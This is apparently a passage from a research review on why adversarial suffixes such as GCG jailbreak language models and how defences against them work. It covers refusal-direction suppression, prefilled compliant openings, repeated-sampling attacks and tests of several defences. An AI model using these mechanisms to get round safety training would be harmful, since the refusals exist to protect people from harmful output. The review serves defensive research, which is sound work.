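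When rule suppression succeeded, GPT-2's attention to the targeted rule fell sharply. In the eighth of the model's 12 layers, for example, the attention weight fell from 0.95 to 0.32 on the simplest problems and from 0.97 to 0.08 on the longest. The GCG strings also contained many words from the conclusion the researchers wanted. For state coercion, the average suffix contained more than half of those words, and replacing them with "and" lowered the success rate from 100% to between 2% and 10%. These suffixes depended on recognizable content, which makes sense because the task requires the model to name particular objects.

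Xue and colleagues studied only rules written in the prompt and exclude rules that a model learns in safety training, so their theory doesn't directly cover refusal. If refusal did work like one of their rules, "if the request is harmful, then refuse", the harmfulness readings that stay positive during GCG attacks would suggest that the attack suppresses the rule rather than the fact that the request is harmful. Xue and colleagues call the link between their theory and large language models "only correlational". They tested Llama-3-8B on 15 prompts, using a hand-written instruction to forget earlier instructions. Attention to the rule fell in most layers, but this is little evidence of how optimized strings work. Their constructed suffixes also contain negative numbers that may not correspond to any real token.

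### How much a few tokens can control

Other researchers have asked how far a short input can steer a model, without a particular mechanism in mind. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) take this question from control theory, which studies how an input signal can move a system into a desired state. The system is the language model, its state is the text so far, and the control input is a short string that someone else chooses. An output is reachable if some string of at most $k$ tokens produces it.

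Their theorem gives a condition under which an output of one attention layer is unreachable. Take the output at some position without any control tokens, and split it into a part along the desired output and a part at right angles to it, $Y_{\perp}$. The control tokens have to cancel the second part. No string of $k$ tokens can do so if

$$\lVert Y_{\perp} \rVert > k\,\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the layer's matrices, the other tokens and the greatest length a control token's vector can have. The limit grows in proportion to $k$, so a longer string rules out fewer outputs.

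The theorem can only show that an output is unreachable, so an output that passes the test may still be out of reach. The limit is probably also very loose in practice, because $\gamma$ contains the exponential of the largest conceivable attention score. The theorem covers a single layer with the other tokens' vectors held fixed, so it doesn't determine how long a suffix must be to stop a complete model from refusing.

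Bhargava and colleagues experimented on three complete models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took short passages from Wikipedia articles and searched for strings of up to 10 tokens that would make a chosen token the most likely one to come next. They succeeded over 97% of the time for the passage's actual next token, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens the model already ranked most likely. For targets spread evenly over the whole ranking, they succeeded 46% of the time in Falcon-7b. Among the targets they reached, unlikely tokens didn't need noticeably longer strings than likely ones. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with strings of four tokens or fewer.

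Training that makes "Sure" an improbable first word may therefore not prevent an optimized prompt from producing it. The comparison isn't exact, because these models hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, the control tokens came before the text, and the search had to change only one output token. A jailbreak must then keep the model from returning to a refusal. The low GCG success rates on models such as Llama-2 also show that either control over the first word doesn't directly lead to harmful answers, or the search often fails to achieve that control.

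Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured control over longer outputs. He changed the vectors of the first $a$ tokens in a text directly, before the first layer, and looked for the longest continuation he could dictate word for word. Its length grew in proportion to $a$:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa\, a, \qquad \kappa = \frac{d\,p}{\chi \log_2 V}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, $p$ is the number of bits in each entry, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\chi$ is the number of input bits needed to fix one output bit. In models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, $\chi$ was always between about 16 and 25.

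A token's vector with 512 entries of 16 bits each contains 8,192 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits. If an attacker must control 20 bits of the vector to determine one bit of output ($\chi = 20$), controlling a single vector is enough to determine about 26 tokens. Fort found about 24 in a model with 70 million parameters, and in some larger cases he controlled up to 1,000 tokens in total.

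Real tokens are far weaker, because choosing one conveys only those 15.6 bits. In the same 70-million-parameter model, an attacker needed about eight input tokens to dictate one output token. Fort found that the two kinds of attack were within a factor of two of each other in strength per bit. He takes this as support for the idea that adversarial attacks work because the attacker controls a larger space than the output they need to fix.

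If it takes eight input tokens to control one output token, a 20-token suffix could control two or three. Safety training has most of its effect on the first few tokens, so on this account that might be enough to change a refusal into a compliant opening. The estimate comes from a very small model without safety training, and it's too strict in at least one way. The formula treats each output token as if it could be anything in the vocabulary, but much of an ordinary sentence is predictable from its beginning. Cherepanova and Zou often got whole sentences out of 20-token prompts. A jailbreak also doesn't need to produce an exact text, because many different replies would count as success.

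These counts of tokens and bits show only that a short string can have enough capacity, not why a model trained to refuse still has a harmful answer for the string to elicit.

### Behaviour that is unlikely but still there

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, address this with a probabilistic model. They describe a language model's distribution over text, $P$, as a mixture of a badly behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

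$$P = w\,P_- + (1-w)\,P_+$$

Safety training makes $w$ small. But $w$ is the weight before the model has read anything, and a prompt $s$ changes it in the same way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis:

$$\log\frac{w_s}{1-w_s} = \log\frac{w}{1-w} + \log\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

where $w_s$ is the weight after the prompt. Text that the badly behaved part would be more likely to write raises its weight.

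Suppose $w$ is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt adds 1 to the right-hand side. The log odds of the badly behaved part start at about −13.8, so 14 sentences make the two parts about equally likely, and 19 give the badly behaved part a weight above 99%. If further training made $w$ a thousand times smaller, an attacker would need only about seven more sentences.

Wolf and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the badly behaved part has any weight, and if its text stays different enough from the other part's as the prompt grows, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as that part. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, they also show that a protective system prompt only delays this, and that a user can produce the same effect gradually in a conversation. Generating several replies and keeping the best-behaved one doesn't guarantee safety either.

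The result depends heavily on the assumption that the model contains a separate, badly behaved part that remains distinguishable. A language model gives nearly any text some tiny probability, but that alone doesn't mean it contains a coherent harmful persona that a prompt could select. The researchers offer some evidence for the assumption. In LLaMA-family models, they measured how distinguishable such parts are and found that suitable prompts moved the model's distribution towards that of the badly behaved part. They also report preliminary signs that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes undesired behaviour more distinguishable, which would make it easier to select with a prompt.

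This supports the theory for long, readable prompts written in the voice of the bad persona, like those the proof constructs. A GCG suffix, by contrast, is short, and both parts of the mixture would be very unlikely to write it. But only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, and that ratio can be large even when both are tiny. In the one-in-a-million example, a 20-token suffix would have to add about 0.7 per token to the natural log of the ratio to make the two parts equally likely. The theory allows for such a string but doesn't predict that one exists or that a search could find it.

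Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a related view of prompts in general. They treat a trained network as a Bayesian predictor that updates its expectations about the current task as it reads. A prompt works by supplying evidence about the task, but for some target tasks no prompt is enough and the weights have to change. They support this with small-scale experiments, none of which involve jailbreaks. If this view also applies to jailbreaks, the most reliable protection would be to remove the harmful behaviour from what the model can predict, so that no prompt could elicit it, because training that only lowers its initial probability would leave it available.

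### Repeated attempts and the strength of a string

A model that samples its replies can refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) studies how the chance of at least one harmful reply grows with the number of samples, and why an adversarial string changes the shape of that growth.

If the model gives a safe reply to a request with probability $P$, then $k$ samples are all safe with probability $P^k$. Averaged over requests, the attack fails with probability $\mathbb{E}[P^k]$. When $P$ is close to 1 for some requests, those requests dominate the average, and it shrinks slowly as $k$ grows. If $P$ were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average would be $1/(k+1)$, or about 2% after 50 samples. If an adversarial string lowered $P$ to 0.9 for even the safest requests, so that $P$ was spread evenly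 between 0 and 0.9, the average would be $0.9^k/(k+1)$, or about 0.01% after 50 samples.

For many samples, Halder and colleagues show that under a mild assumption about the safest requests the failure probability is approximately

$$1-\Pi_k \;\approx\; C\,e^{-\mu k}\,k^{-\nu}$$

where $\Pi_k$ is the success rate after $k$ samples. The constant $\mu$ is zero if some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, which leaves only the slow power law. Otherwise the exponential takes over. In Llama-3.2-3B, most requests had a safe probability near 1 without an attack, and the upper limit fell to about 0.9 with a GCG string.

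To explain what a string does to these constants, the researchers use spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. A spin glass consists of many small magnets that point up or down and pull on one another in conflicting ways, so it has many stable arrangements. In the theory, each arrangement stands for a possible reply, and its energy, which depends on the prompt, determines how likely the model is to give that reply. One cluster of low-energy arrangements represents unsafe replies, and the adversarial string acts as a magnetic field that pulls towards that cluster. Under a weak field, the many competing clusters remain and the success rate grows as a power law. A strong enough field aligns the system with the unsafe cluster, and the failure probability then falls exponentially.

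Open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters showed both patterns, with GCG strings as well as readable jailbreaks. One of OpenAI's models showed only the slower pattern, even under attack, which the researchers attribute to its greater strength. They describe the agreement with the theory as qualitative, and it tests the theory only indirectly. The curve has adjustable constants, and the elementary argument about safe probabilities predicts the same two shapes without a model of magnets. The theory also assumes the thing most in need of explanation, because it defines the field as pointing towards unsafe replies. The researchers motivate this choice with the refusal direction, but they did not measure that direction in these experiments.

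Halder and colleagues also suggest that a jailbreak's length measures the strength of its field, because the fitted constants tended to rise with longer injected prompts. But length can account for only part of that strength, since some GCG suffixes work on almost no requests beyond those they were optimized on, while others of about the same length work on more than half.

### Suffix length and adversarial training

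Suffix length matters for adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to refuse anyway. Finding long suffixes takes a lot of computation, so it would help if training on short ones were enough. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) argues, on theoretical and empirical grounds, that training on short suffixes helps models resist long ones.

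The theory replaces the language model with a linear self-attention model, a simplified transformer that is easier to analyse. Each prompt is a list of numerical examples with their labels, followed by a new example whose label the model must predict. Researchers often use this setting to study how transformers learn from examples in a prompt. The paper then connects it to training language models against adversarial suffixes.

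That connection calls for caution because linear attention has no softmax. A suffix token's influence grows in proportion to its score, so modest increases in score can't give a few tokens nearly all the attention, although they can in a real softmax head.

The one-head example shows why suffix length could matter. Suppose the attack works when the suffix takes 95% of the attention from a 30-token request, and training on 10-token suffixes keeps every suffix token's score at 3 or below. A 10-token suffix could then take at most 87% of the attention and would fail, but a 40-token suffix with the same scores could take 96% and would still work. Training on short suffixes would therefore protect against long ones only if it did more than narrowly stop the short ones. It might push scores well below the level needed to stop short suffixes, or make refusal depend less on the heads whose attention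 a suffix can take. Measuring attention scores before and after such training, with suffixes of several lengths, would show which of these happens in a real model.

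## What happens when the mechanism is blocked

Each account of how suffixes work implies that certain defences should succeed. If a suffix works by hijacking attention at the template tokens, weakening the hijacking should make the attack fail. If it works by suppressing a single refusal direction, a model that refuses along several directions should be harder to jailbreak. Defences can therefore serve as causal tests, provided the model still handles ordinary requests normally, since enough damage to a model will stop almost any attack.

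Researchers can test whether existing suffixes rely on a mechanism by blocking it and trying the same suffixes again. If the suffixes fail, that is only weak evidence that no other string would succeed, because the search that produced them was not run against the defended model. To find out whether attacks need the mechanism at all, researchers have to run a new search against that model.

### Scaling down the strongest attention contributions

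Ben-Tov and colleagues tested their account with a method they call hijacking suppression. It ranks the contributions that attention carries from the user's text to the template tokens by attention weight, then multiplies the top 1% by 0.1. The method requires no training and no knowledge of where a suffix begins, so the same rule applies to ordinary prompts.

The researchers assembled 1,500 prompts with GCG suffixes for each of three models. They measured side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model.

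| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after | Change in MMLU (points) | Change in AlpacaEval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −0.6 | −1.6 |

The starting rates are identical because Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the prompts so that 60% had already worked. The matching rates therefore don't show that the three models are equally vulnerable.

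The result supports the hijacking account. Changing 1% of the contributions stopped most of the attacks and only slightly reduced the models' performance on ordinary tasks. The result also agrees with the earlier finding that attacks weaken when researchers reduce the influence of attention sinks in the suffix. Ordinary replies did change somewhat, though. Their average overlap with the original replies was 0.55 to 0.70 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences and gives identical texts a score of 1. A useful further control would be to scale down a random 1% of the contributions. Most attacks should still work if the account is correct.

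The method doesn't redistribute the attention weight it removes. If a head gives a suffix token a weight of 0.8, suppression reduces it to 0.08, but the request's tokens keep the small weights they had. If the suffix worked only by drawing attention away from the request, suppression should have weakened the attack less than it did. This is weak evidence that the suffix's own contribution matters too, since later layers can respond to the change by attending more to the request, and rescaling inside the model can amplify small contributions.

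At most 16% of the originally successful attacks survived in Gemma2, 27% in Qwen2.5 and 39% in Llama-3.1. The most likely reason some survived is that the suppression is partial. Nearly every attack on Gemma2 failed when the researchers cut the whole path from the suffix to the template tokens. Suppression only weakens 1% of the contributions, to a tenth of their strength. It also selects them by attention weight alone, which can miss influential ones. Some of the selected 1% may come from the request, and weakening those could help the attack.

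This explanation is less certain for Llama-3.1, where the most attacks survived, because the knockout evidence comes from Gemma2. Suffixes might affect Llama's replies partly through another path. If the surviving attacks gradually disappeared as a larger share of the contributions was suppressed, they probably depended on the same path.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested only existing suffixes and did not run a new search against the suppressed models. Their test is good evidence that existing GCG suffixes rely on strong attention contributions, but it does not show whether a new search could find strings that work without them.

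### Passing activations through a sparse autoencoder

Saiyed and colleagues did run a new search against their defended models. They inserted a pretrained sparse autoencoder at one layer and replaced the residual stream $h$ with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it:

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}\big) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The later layers then receive only what a limited number of active features can express. The model's own weights stay the same.

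Across six models, GCG's median success rate fell from 55.0% without the autoencoder to 19.05% with it, using suffixes optimized on the version being tested. The results for individual models, shown in the table, are more complicated. Each figure is the share of about 218 harmful requests per model that led to harmful answers. "Old" suffixes were optimized on the unmodified model, and "new" ones on the model with the autoencoder.

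| Model | Unmodified, old suffixes | Autoencoder, no suffix | Autoencoder, old suffixes | Autoencoder, new suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

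In the two smaller Gemma models, the new suffixes worked three to four times as often as the old ones. Testing with only the old suffixes would have made the defence look far stronger than it was. But in both Llama models, the new suffixes did worse than the old ones and worse than no suffix.

The autoencoder also reduced harmful answers to harmful requests without a suffix, from 30.9% to 16.0% on average, so part of the apparent protection has nothing to do with suffixes. For Llama-3.1 8B, however, the rate rose from 18.8% to 26.1%. Saiyed and colleagues judge side effects mainly by these rates, which are weak evidence of how well a model with an autoencoder performs ordinary tasks.

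The protection also depended on the autoencoder's layer. In Gemma-2 9B, old suffixes succeeded on 0.9% of requests with the autoencoder at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35. By a late layer, the template tokens have probably absorbed most of the suffix's effect, and the reconstruction preserves it. But the success rate didn't rise steadily with depth, and was only 8.1% at layer 30.

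### A blocked search and a removed vulnerability

A defence can make gradients useless for guiding GCG even though strings that would work still exist. This is called gradient masking. Saiyed and colleagues reject this explanation for their results because gradients still pass fully through the autoencoder. They instead propose a "representational bottleneck", in which the limited set of features restricts what the search can exploit.

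However, a gradient can be available and still do little to help the search. In Llama-3.1 8B, adding the autoencoder raised the average cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps from 0.50 to 0.80. The search also made less progress, ending with a loss 31% higher than without the autoencoder. Saiyed and colleagues describe this as stagnation. They also say that the gradients collapse into fewer directions, but that holds only for Llama. In Gemma-2 9B, the effective number of directions barely changed.

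The Llama results show that a search can stall even when better strings exist. On Llama-3.3 70B with the autoencoder, the new suffixes succeeded 5.5% of the time and the old ones 18.1%, so the search missed strings that worked about three times as often. However, GCG optimizes only for the opening of the response, so the new suffixes may have been better at producing that opening and still scored worse with the judge.

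A longer search supports the same conclusion. When the researchers tripled the search length on 50 requests, the success rate of suffixes optimized on Llama-3.1 8B with the autoencoder rose from 24% to 64% against the unmodified model. The shorter search had evidently missed many effective suffixes. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that extra optimization doesn't easily defeat the defence, but they report the longer search only for old suffixes on the modified model and new suffixes on the unmodified one. Testing their conclusion would require new suffixes on the modified model.

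The median success rate of BEAST, a gradient-free search, also fell, from 19.35% to 9.7%. Bad gradients can't explain this drop, since BEAST doesn't use them. The drop may support the bottleneck explanation, but it may simply reflect the general decline in harmful answers, because BEAST hardly worked as an attack in this experiment. On the unmodified models, its suffixes produced harmful answers 20.4% of the time on average, less often than the plain requests did.

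The autoencoder probably disrupts many existing suffixes and makes new ones harder for GCG to find. Neither effect identifies the mechanism that suffixes use, because the reconstruction alters everything in the residual stream at once. The overlap in features between suffixes doesn't identify it either, since random texts overlapped about as much.

### Training several refusal directions

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* uses repeated rounds of training to give a model several refusal directions that can each work alone. In every round, the researchers find a direction that controls refusal, remove it from the model's activations together with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the first $k$ directions, the removal is

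$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h$$

A separate part of the training keeps replies to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

After ten rounds of training, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to only 1% of harmful requests when the researchers removed all ten directions. In a comparison model, each training round had removed only the latest direction, and that model gave harmful answers 97% of the time when they removed all ten. The comparison model also had several directions that could cause refusal, but they didn't work as backups for one another.

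The researchers ran new GCG searches against every trained model. The attacks succeeded 17.5% to 59.5% of the time on the five original models, but only 1% to 3% of the time after training. Each model's average accuracy on six general benchmarks fell by less than a point. The main drawback was that models answered fewer harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama-2-7B went from answering 72% of them to 46%, and Gemma-2-9B from 100% to 76%.

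To see what the attacks did inside the trained Llama-3-8B, the paper measured how similar its activations were to each direction. Only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful requests. GCG lowered activity along all five by just 10% to 15%. PAIR and AutoDAN, which produce readable prompts, lowered it by 53% to 58% along the first two and by 25% to 45% along the other three.

The paper takes this as confirmation that some directions always remain active to enforce refusal. The better evidence for that is PAIR, which weakened two directions by more than half but succeeded only 1.5% of the time, compared with 18.5% on the original model. AutoDAN's failure is uninformative because it never succeeded on the original Llama-3-8B either.

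GCG's suffixes didn't lower any direction very much. This suggests a slightly different kind of failure from one in which a suffix suppresses one direction but the others still block the attack. Strings that reduce several directions at once may be rare, or the search may get poor guidance in the trained model. Because these suffixes almost always failed, we can't use this measurement to distinguish between the two explanations.

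After the training, Llama-3-8B was still vulnerable to prefilled replies. When the researchers began its reply with part of a compliant answer, it went on to give a harmful answer 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. The defence therefore seems to protect this model from GCG mainly by stopping the attack from eliciting such an opening. The trained Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 models continued harmfully at most 5.5% of the time, which suggests that their new refusal mechanisms also act later in the reply.

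The trained model may still depend on some directions more than others. Removing the usual difference-in-means direction made the original Llama-3-8B give harmful answers to 92% of harmful requests, while the trained version gave none. But removing a direction found by optimization instead raised the trained version's rate to 17%.

### Traps for the search

*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) interferes with the search for a jailbreak suffix. It trains a small adapter to draw searches such as GCG toward 100 unusual strings, called traps, and to make the model reply harmlessly when a trap is present. A search should then either settle on a trap and fail, or succeed with a suffix containing a trap that the defender can recognize.

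The researchers ran five attacks against the trained versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, with 100 requests for each combination of attack and model. They report an average success rate of "below 0.01%", but their table gives rates as fractions, so 0.01 means 1%. They also don't count successful jailbreaks that contain a trap. Of the 1,500 attempts, 124 produced harmful answers, 109 of which contained a trap. Counting all 124 raises the success rate to about 8%. For GCG alone, successes fell from about 106 of 300 attempts to 9, which is still a large reduction.

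On Qwen, Du and colleagues also tested a GCG attacker who knew all the traps and avoided them. The attack failed on all 25 requests, and longer searches also failed. This is a stronger test than most defences face, but it covers only one model and few requests. MMLU scores fell by 1.5 points in Qwen, 0.7 in Llama and 4.2 in Vicuna.

Something other than the traps may be protecting the models. When the researchers left out any one of the four trap-related parts of the training, GCG still failed on all 25 requests. In two of these variants, none of the suffixes GCG found contained a trap. The harmful training questions and the test requests also come from the same 100-request benchmark, so the models may have learned something about those requests in particular.

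The paper's explanation is that training creates a rugged loss landscape in which the search gets stuck. Its measurements are hard to reconcile with this, because the attack loss fell by a larger fraction of its starting value in the trained models than in the original ones. A lower loss means the search made the compliant opening more likely. Training may instead have weakened the link between that opening and a harmful answer, so that a search can lower the loss and still produce nothing harmful.

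Du and colleagues also report almost no transfer of suffixes between each original model and its trained version. Suffixes from the original models never succeeded on the trained ones, which the researchers attribute to how the adapter changes the model. But they trained the adapter to resist suffixes, so the result doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning would have the same effect. Earlier work suggests that jailbreaks for a model often still work on its fine-tuned versions. A comparison with an adapter of the same size, trained only on ordinary instructions, would separate the effect of the defence from that of fine-tuning.
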